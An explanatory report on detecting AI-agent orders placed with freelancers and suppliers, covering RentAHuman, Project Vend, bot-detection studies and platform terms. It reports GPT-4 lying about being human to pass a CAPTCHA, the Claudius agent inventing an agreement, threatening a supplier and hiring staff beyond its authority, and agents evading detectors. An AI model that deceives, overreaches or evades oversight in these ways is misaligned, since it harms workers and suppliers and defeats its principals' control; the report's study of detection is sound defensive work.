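# Detecting Orders Placed by AI Systems with Freelancers, Suppliers and Contract Manufacturers

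## How AI systems order physical work

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions with little step-by-step direction from a person. It can search the web, write to a stranger, post a job or pay a bill. Because it has no body, it has to find a person or a company to do physical tasks such as collecting a parcel, restocking a shelf or cutting a metal part. It can now do this through the same websites, email addresses and payment systems that human customers use. A freelance platform, a wholesaler or a contract manufacturer (a firm that makes parts to other firms' designs) may therefore receive an order from software without knowing it.

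An AI-originated order is one that an AI agent both composed and placed, whether or not a person asked for it. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The accountable party is the identified person or company that a court could hold responsible for the order. Usually one firm is both. When a café chain's purchasing agent reorders paper cups, for example, the chain is the principal and the accountable party, and the supplier knows whom to bill. Problems arise when the supplier cannot tell who the principal is, or when there is none.

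### One order from start to finish

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people, publishes instructions for software to read. Open Skill Index's *Skills rentahuman* reproduces them. One sample job pays a fixed $35 for going to the post office, showing identification and picking up a package.

Before an agent can post that job, it needs access to an account. The agent requests a pairing code from the site and gives it to its operator (the person who runs the agent), who enters the code on the site. The site then issues an API key. An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that one program uses to work with another, and the key is a secret string that identifies the account behind each command. RentAHuman also accepts commands through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.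 Both are programmatic channels, which let software place orders without using the web pages meant for people.

The agent searches the worker profiles by skill, city and hourly rate, which doesn't require a key. It posts the job with a title, a description, a price, a place and the number of people wanted, from one to 500. People apply and the agent accepts one of them. Alternatively, the agent writes to a worker directly and agrees terms. The platform holds the money in escrow while the worker does the job. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, an entry in a directory of such interfaces, lists two ways of paying in, by card or in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar. After doing the job, the worker sends back proof. Becher's (2026) *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes this as typically a photograph with a time stamp or location data. The agent reviews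 the proof and releases the payment if it passes. After a direct hire, the platform pays the worker automatically two days after the deadline unless the agent has opened a dispute.

The operator's involvement can range from typing in one code to much closer oversight, even between jobs that look identical to the worker. According to Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, RentAHuman's documentation provides for a person who supervises the agent and approves its payments. The hiring platform OpenTrain makes such approval compulsory. Its *Human Approvals (Co-Sign)* explains that a command that would move money only creates a pending request, which a signed-in person must confirm before it takes effect.

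An agent that buys goods follows much the same steps, but it uses a catalogue or quotation form instead of worker profiles and receives a delivery notice instead of a photograph. How much the seller can check depends partly on how the order is sent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, notes that a command sent through an API is comparatively easy to inspect because it names the operation and its details, and the service can authenticate the caller and record the request. The review also warns that standards such as MCP make systems easier to connect without making the delegation behind a command trustworthy. A valid key shows which account a command came from, but not whether the account's owner wanted the order placed.

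### From a staged test to a marketplace

The first well-known case was a test of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was then evaluating models for dangerous abilities, examined whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without help. In one exercise, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, so it asked a worker on the errand marketplace TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 said no and claimed to have poor eyesight. The worker then provided the solution.

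GPT-4 did not hire a human by itself, though people often tell the story that way. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand, opening pages, clicking, typing and describing the result back to it. The researchers had also set the task. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report described the model as ineffective at acquiring resources and replicating on its own. GPT-4 did supply the wording, including the lie, which shows that asking a customer whether it is a machine is a weak check.

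In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for wholesalers and requested human labour by email at an hourly fee, mostly for restocking. The fridge, snacks and customers were real, but the ordering was partly simulated. The email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

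Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two sellers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee had requested. It also refused requests for sensitive items. It failed as a business, mainly because it gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them and sold tungsten cubes below cost. A failure more relevant to suppliers came at the end of March, when Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to switch to another restocking service and claimed to have signed the original contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional home address. A supplier dealing with such an agent could receive a confident message about an agreement that never existed.

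The second phase used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), better tools and written procedures, and expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). Claudius could now browse suppliers' websites, but it still could not pay, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before every purchase. Anthropic also lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters found their own ways to get free goods from it.

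RentAHuman opened on 1 February 2026. Becher reports that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo built it in a day and a half with AI coding tools and launched it with a co-founder, Patricia Tani. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some of the first jobs, including $100 for holding up a sign announcing that an AI had paid for it, and $5 for photographs of things an AI might find fascinating or confusing. The site became a company with a team of three and backing from the start-up investor Y Combinator, though The Decoder had thought it was probably a joke. By early December 2026, its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, promoted sign campaigns, design comparisons and user testing to human customers at least as prominently as it promoted workers to agents.

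### Many workers, few jobs

RentAHuman's sign-up figures are large, and nearly all come from the platform itself. In its first days the site claimed more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Heise online's *Rent a human* reported over 500,000 workers before the end of February. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary from July, gives 776,000, and the site's front page gave 787,000 in early December. Well over half the profiles therefore date from the first month, and growth had almost stopped by the second half of the year. Because creating a profile is free, the total is better read as a sign of curiosity than as the size of a workforce.

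Demand is far smaller than supply and harder to measure. In March, Becher reported more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 active "bounties", the site's word for posted jobs. Tani confirmed to Becher that more than 5,500 jobs had been completed. The 11,300 figure may overstate the number of separate postings. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that 303 postings collected in February offered 12,049 places in total, exactly the number that the homepage then showed as total bounties. The revenue figure also needs careful interpretation. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo reports $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. This more likely came from the $9.99 monthly subscription for verified accounts than from the platform's cut of finished jobs, which does not recur.

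*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) provides the best count of who posts the jobs. YeckehZaare gathered every listing that public searches returned on 31 May 2026 and removed advertisements and other non-jobs, which left 779. The requesters or the platform had already cancelled 404 of these. The site's data labelled the requester as human in 676 of the 779 listings, as an agent or bot in 72 and as "other" in 31. The 72 agent or bot listings appeared under only 20 displayed names. Of two rival marketplaces, one had a single listing and the other had none.

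The agents' share is about 9% according to these labels, but the labels come from the users or the platform, and YeckehZaare stresses that they cannot show who designed or supervised a task. An agent can work through an account labelled human, and a person can closely supervise a supposed bot. Becher recounts that a Wired reporter who offered himself for hire, even at $5 an hour, got few responses, and that those he did get came from supposedly autonomous bots closely managed by founders promoting their AI start-ups. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. In October, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the platform paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them for the job.

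### Ordinary purchasing by agents

Beyond RentAHuman, agents also do routine buying for companies, though figures on this are scarce. Software has long reordered stock by fixed rules, such as buying another pallet when fewer than ten remain. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a law firm's briefing from May 2026, describes newer software that places purchase orders, adjusts safety stocks and picks carriers, often with little or no human approval. According to the firm, Walmart uses agents to replenish inventory and re-route shipments, and agents at the freight company Flexport autonomously manage about 40% of its freight forwarding.

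Both claims are second-hand, and the briefing cites no filing or announcement by either company. The 40% figure covers shipment routing and disruption handling, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of orders that AI agents place.

First-hand figures exist for smaller transactions. In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace among its San Francisco staff, in which Claude interviewed people about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them. Each agent had $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals, for goods from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, which the owners then exchanged in person. On the Y Combinator page, RentAHuman describes uses including data collection for robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. A law firm's summary, one office experiment and a start-up's pitch are not enough to estimate a growth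 rate, but they suggest that most AI-originated orders are likely to be for stock, errands and second-hand goods, placed for someone who wanted them.

### Four situations behind an order

Zhu and Cai rank agents by how much authority they are given, from recommending actions, to taking reversible steps with approval, to making changes directly. It helps recipients of orders to distinguish four situations.

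A person may use AI only to draft the order, for example by having a chatbot write a job description, then reading it through and posting it. The text may sound machine-written, but the order is not AI-originated, because a person placed it and is responsible for it.

An agent may order within its authority, as the bargaining agents in Project Deal did with their $100 and as a replenishment agent does while it keeps to its limits. Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to put in writing the dollar values, quantities and routing changes above which the agent must turn to a human. An agent can still order badly without exceeding its authority. This could happen in one of the firm's hypothetical cases, where an agent misreads duplicated sales data and buys far too much stock.

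An agent may exceed its authority, as happened on a small scale in Project Vend. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although nobody had authorised it to hire people. It backed off when a colleague pointed this out. On another occasion, Claudius and a second agent, installed as the shop's chief executive, were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought in January until an employee stepped in. A 1958 US law forbids that type of contract. Staff could see both exchanges because they took place on the company's own messaging system, but an outside guard or onion wholesaler would have seen only an offer.

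Finally, an agent may have no accountable party. It might act on its own account, with money that no person controls, or it might have a principal whom nobody can identify. A seller can't tell these two situations apart. None of the cases described so far is a clear example, because a company, a researcher or an operator was behind each one. JURIST describes a similar idea from 1986, when the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that replaces its workers and managers with machines, buys back its own shares and keeps trading, with outsiders hardly noticing. An agent is not a legal person, so someone else has to be the party to any contract it makes. JURIST lists the developer, the account holder and the platform as candidates.

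An operator's control over an AI system depends largely on knowing what it is doing and being able to stop it, so safety researchers worry about agents that overstep their authority and agents that have no principal. Money, hired labour and equipment are useful for almost any goal, and an agent that can obtain them unobserved is harder to stop. The 2023 test was meant to examine this risk, and Anthropic wrote in its first report on the shop that more capable AIs may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. The principal is the person most likely to notice a bad order, but may not know the order exists if the agent has gone beyond its instructions. In that case, or if there is no principal, the worker or supplier may be the first person to look at it.

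Having a second AI supervise the first may not prevent mistakes. In Project Vend, the chief-executive agent approved requests for lenient financial treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed the agent's shortcomings to its having the same underlying model as Claudius, with many of the same blind spots. For the same reason, large numbers of agents built on similar models may make the same mistakes at the same time.

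Mehta and Deshkumar distinguish a human criminal who uses an agent from an agent that acts beyond what its principal approved. In the first case, the agent does what its principal wants, but the principal intends harm. JURIST describes a hypothetical stalker who gives an agent a single instruction, to find out a person's daily routine. The agent splits the task into errands for different workers. One notes when somebody leaves a building, another photographs an address, and a third records which car is parked outside a house. None of them learns what the errands are for. Identifying and stopping the stalker would deal with that threat, but it would not help against an agent whose principal is honest and unaware of what it is doing, or an agent that has no principal.

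### Three questions for the seller

A platform or supplier cannot see any of this directly. It has an order, some account details and a payment, from which it can try to work out whether an AI system placed the order, who is responsible for it, and whether what was ordered is dangerous.

Whether a machine placed an order, whether anyone answers for it and whether its contents are dangerous are separate questions. A café chain's AI system can order cups, which are harmless, on behalf of a known company. A person can order something dangerous through a web form under a false name. A licensed laboratory's AI agent can lawfully order a hazardous chemical that the laboratory uses every week. A stalker can use an AI system to order errands that each look harmless individually. A seller who assumes that nobody answers for a machine-placed order, or that its contents are dangerous, will mostly turn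 away legitimate customers like the café chain.

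## Recognising machine-placed jobs on a freelance platform

A freelance platform has more information about an order than the worker who takes it, who sees a title, a description, a price and a name. The platform also records the channel through which the posting arrived, the second it arrived, the account that sent it and what else that account has posted. If the customer used a web page, the platform may also have a log of mouse movements and keystrokes. The channel is the most reliable of these signals and writing style is the least. Even the channel shows only that software sent the order, not that an AI system decided to place it.

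The fullest evidence from a working marketplace comes from Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers who downloaded the public postings on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after the site opened. They obtained 303 postings, sorted them by channel, looked for traces of automation, and judged which ones were abusive. More than half the postings (57.1%) dated from 5 to 9 February, so the study is a better guide to the site's launch than to a settled market.

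### The channel

RentAHuman gives every poster an identifier whose first letters show whether the poster logged in through MCP, with an API key, or in a browser. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that the server assigns these letters, so a poster who uses the API cannot pass as a web customer. By this measure, 47 postings came through MCP, 52 through API keys and 204 through the website, so the programmatic channels accounted for 99 of the 303 postings, or 32.7%.

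The researchers call this share a lower bound because software that operates an ordinary browser gets the same prefix as a person. It is a lower bound for postings sent by software, but not necessarily for postings by AI agents. Someone with an API key can write a short script that posts the same advertisement in ten cities without AI, and a person may have to approve every posting made through an MCP connection. The 99 postings also came from only 28 identifiers, and the five busiest produced 49 of them, so one more or one fewer heavy user could have changed the total noticeably. The share fell from roughly 39% in the first five days to 24.3% afterwards.

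The site also had a field for the type of poster, but it was nearly useless because it read "human" for 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. According to YeckehZaare's count, the field had come into some use by the end of May. A platform that wants to know which orders came from software should check its own login records and ignore the poster type given in the profile. Disclosure law determines whether the platform must pass that information on to workers.

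A platform that treats orders placed through its API as suspect would burden the customers who made themselves easiest to identify. A company that sets up its purchasing agent properly will register for an API key and use it, while a fraudster can place orders through a browser instead.

### Timing, repeated wording and return addresses

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three further signs that software was behind the 99 postings. The first was speed. They measured the time between consecutive postings within each group, programmatic and web. The median gap was 240 seconds for programmatic postings and 2,021 seconds, nearly 34 minutes, for web postings. This contrast is stronger than it looks, because there were half as many programmatic postings over the same days. If both groups had been posted at an even pace, the programmatic gaps would have been about twice as long as the web gaps, but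 the programmatic postings came in clumps.

Speed is a poor test for any single posting, though. Gaps of under a minute made up 41.8% of the programmatic gaps (41) and 16.7% of the web gaps (34). Almost half the postings flagged by a one-minute cutoff would therefore have come from the website. Some of those web pairs were probably posted by two unrelated people, because the method pools all the accounts in a group. A platform would do better to time each account separately. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and one API account posted nine with a median gap of 43 seconds. Nobody writes and prices a new job in 28 seconds, although a person can paste in a batch prepared beforehand. Timing also can't identify an agent that posts one errand a week, as a well-behaved personal assistant would.

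To find repeated wording, the researchers compared every pair of titles using a standard similarity score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and grouped the titles that scored above 0.7. They found 55 groups of near-duplicates, and the result changed little at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. Among the programmatic postings, the same accounts repeated requests for software subtasks, phone checks and photographs. But the researchers did not split the 55 groups by channel, so the study cannot show how much more common repetition is among machine-placed jobs. People who hire frequently also keep templates, so a cleaning company that advertises the same shift in twelve towns will look like a script, whether or not it uses one to post the jobs, as it may well do.

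The third sign is the address to which the worker must send the results. Thirty-three postings contained outside web addresses, and only 13 of those came through programmatic channels. People also link to survey forms and company websites, so the kind of address matters more than its presence. One group of postings asked workers to telephone a public library, confirm its opening hours, and send the answer, the number dialled and the time of the call to a temporary web address that forwards data to a private computer. Some postings gave the address 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so a worker who opened it would have reached their own machine. A person who reread the posting would probably have caught the mistake, so it is good evidence that software filled in the text and nobody checked it. This sign is unlikely to last, because it depends on a beginner's error.

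These signs are stronger evidence when they appear together. Each of the five busiest programmatic accounts showed at least two of the three, and automation is the most likely explanation for them. It is harder to say whether the automation included an AI model that chose what to order. The best candidates are an account named "Cursor Agent", which posted seven design and programming jobs, apparently from inside a code editor, and one named "Clawdia", which requested that a cold soft drink be delivered to a man at the door of a Barcelona venue at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar cannot rule out that a person was operating either account.

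### Account and payment history

An account's history is mainly evidence of who is responsible for an order, and less of whether software placed it. Platforms hold much of this history. Taskrabbit's privacy policy lists the time, date and place of each booking among the data it collects, along with fraud-detection information from outside firms. A change in how an account is used is probably more informative than any single entry. If an account that has been used to hire a gardener twice a year posts thirty jobs overnight, either its owner has connected an agent or someone else has gained access to it. The first explanation is innocent, and it will become the more common one as agents spread.

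Names and badges are of little help in recognising machine-placed jobs. The busiest MCP account on RentAHuman posted under three names, "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Mehta and Deshkumar compare this to social-media bots that change names to avoid being linked, but a developer trying out a new tool could leave the same trail. In either case, the account's permanent identifier linked the postings. Mehta and Deshkumar also found the site's "certified" badge on several of the postings they judged abusive.

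An account with a long, clean history can be bought. Comparitech, a consumer-security site, found hundreds of Upwork accounts for sale on the open web, at an average asking price of over $1,300. These were freelancer accounts, and freelancers have more to gain from a good reputation than customers do. But a platform that relaxed its checks for long-standing customers would create the same market for their accounts.

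Payment in cryptocurrency would have been a poor way to detect machine-placed jobs on RentAHuman, even though a software agent can hold a digital wallet more easily than a bank account. Only 13 of the 303 postings quoted a price in a cryptocurrency, so even if all 13 had come through programmatic channels, the rule would have missed 86 of the 99 postings that did.

### Browser behaviour

The methods above work on any order, but mouse movements and keystrokes exist only when the customer uses a web page. There, they are the only way to notice an agent using the same pages as people. Conventional bot defences are little help with orders sent through an API because, as Mehta and Deshkumar point out, those requests carry a valid key and look legitimate.

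In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran the most useful comparison for a platform, because people and agents did the same tasks. They built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. Seven browser agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students did each task three times. The site recorded each visitor's browser fingerprint (technical details the browser reveals, such as screen size, fonts and time zone) and behavioural fingerprint (how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse).

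The behaviour separated the groups almost perfectly. The agents' pointers jumped to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers travelled across the screen. Several agents pasted whole texts or filled in fields directly, and those that typed left only milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and less evenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify each visitor as a human or one of the seven agents. They measured it by the F1 score, which combines the share of identifications that were correct with the share of cases found, and equals 1 when there are no errors. The classifier scored 0.999 using behaviour alone, 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone, and 1 using both.

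Those scores fell when the classifier was tested on a task it had not seen in training, to between 0.63 and 0.80 for behaviour alone and between 0.93 and 0.97 for the combination. Part of the drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which matters less to a platform than mistaking a person for a machine. A freelance site could not expect a ready-made classifier to match the laboratory results on its own job form. It would have to collect examples from that form, and collect new ones as the agents change. The sample of people is also narrow. Someone who dictates, uses a screen reader, or pastes in a description they have already written will lack some of the habits that marked the students as human.

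Existing defences did much worse. Wang and colleagues switched on the free tools of Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, and only one of the seven agents failed to finish its tasks. That agent, Manus, identifies itself to Cloudflare, which is probably how the tools recognised it. Sites would not have to guess if agents signed their requests cryptographically, but signing is voluntary.

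*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) examines why ordinary bot detectors miss AI agents. The researchers recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser, and tested them on four detectors trained to sort visitors into humans and bots. Three of the detectors each classified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the detectors identified every agent session. The signal came from the toolkit that operates the browser. Such toolkits click without the stream of small movements that a physical mouse produces, and this absence remained detectable when the researchers disguised the pointer's path. The method therefore detects browser automation, but a platform can't use it to determine how much the AI decided. An ordinary script using the same toolkit could leave a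 similar signal.

The perfect score deserves some caution. The humans solved CAPTCHAs, while the agent filled in forms, searched and read Wikipedia, so some of the difference between them may come from the tasks. The study also tested only one AI model with one toolkit. Its results show that a high detection rate can be misleading. Using only the straightness of the pointer's path caught every agent, but it also flagged every human as an agent. Combining the rate of mouse events with the share of clicks without any preceding movement caught every agent with very few false alarms.

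A site can also look for signs of an AI agent in the connection. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested six AI agents against defences including a notice asking bots to stay away, CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles and Cloudflare's free products. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could distinguish all six from people by combining details of the network connection, the web request and the browser, without observing behaviour. Tools meant to hide automation often made an agent easier to detect.

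Most of the errors behind the weak result for browser fingerprints in Wang and colleagues came from three agents that shared fingerprints with one another, so that result contradicts this one less than it seems to. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the researchers warn against reading much into that because the students used their own computers. A freelance platform would find it hard to detect an agent running on the customer's own laptop, in their own browser and over their home connection, because most of the technical details would belong to a real person.

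Behavioural signs also differ between studies. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) likewise reports that mouse and keyboard patterns can separate agents whose network traces look alike, but it found that Skyvern, an open-source agent, combined mouse and keyboard use in a human-like way. In *FP-Agent*, Skyvern jumped from click to click like the other agents. Differences in versions, tasks and measurements could each explain this. Online survey researchers have had the same trouble for longer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends logging keystrokes and mouse paths, but notes that newer models already vary their mouse movements.

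High detection rates on today's agents may not last. The three-way detectors of Choudhary and colleagues withstood every disguise the researchers tried, but *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that an agent built for concealment could pass every check in its benchmark. Browser behaviour is therefore best for detecting the undisguised agents of ordinary customers, who are the least concern to a platform.

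Automation detection also flags people who aren't running a bot. *Use bots and other automation properly*, a help page from the large freelance marketplace Upwork, has a section for these users. The usual cause is a browser extension that refreshes pages, watches for new jobs or replays clicks. Upwork makes no exceptions for these extensions, and anyone who uses one again will face another suspension, which can mean lost income for a freelancer.

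### The style of the text

Polished, evenly structured prose suggests that a language model helped write a job description, but it doesn't show who placed the order. Platforms now offer AI writing tools to their users. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* describes how Upwork's assistant Uma drafts proposals for freelancers. Fiverr (2026) advertises AI-assisted project briefs to customers, so an ordinary customer can produce a model-written brief by pressing a button. A better method, taken from guidance on online surveys, is to log when a participant leaves the window and returns. This can reveal a person copying text from a chatbot, though there is nothing wrong with doing that on a hiring site.

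Explicit statements about whether a client is an AI or a human are also unreliable. One RentAHuman posting, sent through MCP under the name "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for a 3D model of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." It gave dimensions and the positions of screws and camera holes. Mehta and Deshkumar consider this consistent with an agent writing for itself, and the account's rapid posting supports that reading. But an amateur robot builder could have given the same details and meant the line as a joke, and many of the site's early customers were people advertising AI products. A claim to be human is even less reliable, since GPT-4 claimed in 2023 to be a person with poor eyesight.

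### Six kinds of abuse and seven rules

After sorting the 303 postings by channel, Mehta and Deshkumar looked for harmful ones. Each read all the postings separately, marked those relevant to security, and assigned them to six classes.

| Class | Postings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | Open new email and phone accounts, $12–15 each, up to 100 workers |
| Standing in for someone | 4 | Attend job interviews and daily meetings as another person, $60 an hour |
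| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Photograph a glacier with location data, $10 |
| Social-media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account, $1 each, 500 workers |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | Unspecified assistance, $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange through a link, $3–5 |

The study then applied seven simple rules, made of keywords and numerical thresholds, to the same postings. The rules covered requests to create accounts (8 postings), shared passwords (4), contact or payment outside the platform (18), one-time codes (1), confidentiality or impersonation (2), many places at a low price (35), and the buying of followers (5). They flagged 52 postings (17.2%), some under several rules. The study counts 51 of these as correct and one as a false positive. RentAHuman appeared to have no such screening at the time, and a request for 100 accounts with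 shared passwords stayed up for its full term.

The result is fair evidence that a platform can catch crude abuse with few resources, but a platform shouldn't rely on the figure of one false positive.

The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the data, and argue that this prevented circularity. It kept the rules from influencing the first round of labels, but it also meant that the researchers knew which postings the rules had to catch. They never tried the rules on postings they hadn't seen, and keywords chosen to fit 303 examples will nearly always fit those examples well. The rules also had some influence on later labels. They flagged two postings that one coder had thought borderline, and after discussion the two coders confirmed both as abuse. The study left obvious tests and spam out of its count of false positives.

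The totals do not agree either. The six classes add up to 35 postings, with two postings counted twice, yet Mehta and Deshkumar report 51 correct hits for the rules. They do not explain the difference. The rule about many places at a low price accounts for most of the difference, with 34 hits counted as correct. Five of the 35 classified postings, the four for stand-ins and the one about login codes, offered a single place each, so that rule could have caught at most 30 of them. If the class totals are right, at least 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms. That is a third of all flags instead of one in 52, and about 6% of the harmless postings instead of 0.4%.

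The reported agreement between the coders, a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, has a similar problem. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The coders disagreed on 24 postings, or 7.9%. For a yes-or-no label, that many disagreements cannot give a kappa above about 0.84. If between a ninth and a sixth of the postings were abusive, as the study's totals imply, kappa is between 0.6 and 0.7, which is still decent agreement. The paper also gives total applications as 50,953 in one place and 29,953 in another, so it seems wise to treat all its smaller counts as approximate.

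Platforms also have to decide what counts as abuse. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance postings were the calls about a library's opening hours, and the coders also marked the soft drink in Barcelona as relevant to security. They reasoned that software that can send someone to check a library could send someone to check anything. That is true of the software's capability, but a moderator has to judge the individual posting and would surely allow the library call. Other postings are alarming on any reading, such as one that asked a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person.

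The broad rule about low prices and many openings would cause the most trouble on another platform. It matches jobs that buy followers, but also a job paying 200 people $5 each to photograph their kitchens for a robotics company, a kind of data collection that RentAHuman itself promotes.

### Abuse without agents

The seven rules check a posting's wording, price and number of places, not whether a machine placed it, so they would apply equally to a human fraudster. This is sensible because postings for fraudulent accounts and stand-ins came through the website as well as through programmatic channels. But postings for reconnaissance, referral fraud and social-media manipulation came disproportionately from software, though the last two classes had only five postings each.

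People were posting such jobs long before AI agents could. In *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues studied more than seven years of data from the marketplace Freelancer.com and posted some jobs themselves to see who would take them. According to Krebs on Security's report on the study, 65% to 70% of more than 84,000 jobs appeared legitimate. The rest fell into four main groups: registering and verifying accounts, buying friends and followers, manipulating search rankings, and posting advertisements or bulk mail. Two of these groups also appear on RentAHuman, almost unchanged.

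Roughly 30% to 35% of those jobs were abusive, on a site whose customers were people. On RentAHuman in February 2026, the share was about 12% by the class totals and 17% by the rules. The comparison is weak because the definitions differ and the RentAHuman data covers only 303 postings from a launch fortnight, against seven years of data for the other site. Still, it doesn't support the idea that opening a marketplace to software makes abuse unusually common. Prices don't support it either. In 2011 a thousand phone-verified Gmail accounts cost $300, or 30 cents each, while the RentAHuman postings offered $12 to $15 for an account, so someone who wanted accounts in bulk had little reason to buy them there.

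The older work also showed that screening can go beyond keywords. In a companion project, researchers at the University of California, San Diego applied topic modelling, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, to the text of the Freelancer.com postings. They judged it an effective and largely automatic way to monitor abusive jobs. Topic modelling depends less on exact phrases than a keyword list does, so it is harder to evade by rewording a posting. It uses only the text, so it can be applied whether a person or an AI system wrote the posting.

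Neither approach helps when each posting is harmless by itself, as with errands that a stalker might divide among several workers. To detect these, a platform has to connect postings by account, place and time. In this case, knowing that one agent placed them all would help.

### What the platforms allow

A platform can make machine-placed jobs easier to detect by restricting automation to an approved channel. Upwork requires anyone who wants to automate part of their work to apply for an API key, and it reviews both the account and the intended use. It defines a bot broadly, as any tool that acts faster or more often than a person could, and penalties for unapproved use range from a warning to a permanent block. Even customers with a key may not send mass invitations to freelancers, and they can lose access if they use the key outside its approved purpose. These rules make the channel a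 stronger signal, because approved customers can automate through the API and automation anywhere else is already a breach.

In mid-2026 Upwork went further and invited some users to connect outside AI agents through MCP. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, describes three levels of permission. An agent may search, read and draft without asking. It may prepare a job posting, but the user must confirm it before it goes out. Only the user, logged in on Upwork itself, may create a contract or move money. Every message or posting an agent writes must carry a label saying so, and the user is liable for everything the agent does. ConductAtlas also recorded an 8 July revision that rearranged these terms but changed little of their substance.

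Under such terms, a job drafted by an agent is not strictly an AI-originated order, since a person places it. How much that distinction matters depends on whether the person reads the draft before clicking the button, which Upwork can't tell from the click. ConductAtlas notes that in a pilot called Upwork Now, the platform's own systems may use AI matching to invite freelancers to jobs. A freelancer who receives an invitation seconds after a job appears therefore can't infer that the client is a machine.

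Other marketplaces address the matter less directly. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, allows scripts that don't call the site continuously and at high frequency, and makes users responsible for any they run. Fiverr publishes guidance for language models on how to find and describe its services, and asks them to avoid pages behind a login. A chatbot that follows this guidance can recommend a designer but will stay off the pages where a customer would place an order.

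The delivery terms in Taskrabbit (2026), dated May, forbid customers to use AI to create an account or impersonate someone, and forbid tools that mask an internet address. Their clause against robots and scripts concerns data harvesting and does not plainly prevent an AI agent from booking a van through an account that a person opened. Customers must use their legal names. If they authorise someone else to book for them, they are fully responsible for what that "Customer Agent" does. The general terms in Taskrabbit (2024) already included this responsibility clause. It describes the agent as a person, presumably because its drafters had an assistant or a relative in mind. It would be natural to apply the clause to software as well, which would make the customer responsible for most machine-placed bookings, provided that the name on the account belongs to a real customer.

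## Verifying an agent and the party behind it

A clause that makes customers responsible for their agents' bookings helps a platform only if it knows who the customer is and can show that the agent was working for them. An honest company can supply both facts with the order by giving its agent a delegation credential, a signed digital statement that a named party has authorised the agent to do certain things within certain limits. Identity companies sell checks on such evidence as "know your agent", a name modelled on banks' "know your customer" checks. The checks cover who the agent is, what it is authorised to do and whom it acts for.

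Customers choose whether to offer a credential, so platforms also use timing and mouse movements to help detect agents that don't show one. Checking credentials should rarely flag an honest order that carries a valid one. But sellers who treat a missing credential as a bad sign will raise false alarms, because most honest agents don't have one yet.

### How a digital signature works

Many agents identify themselves with a password or an API key, which they send to the seller each time. Anyone who intercepts it or finds it in a file can use it too. A digital signature lets the sender prove that it holds a secret without sending it.

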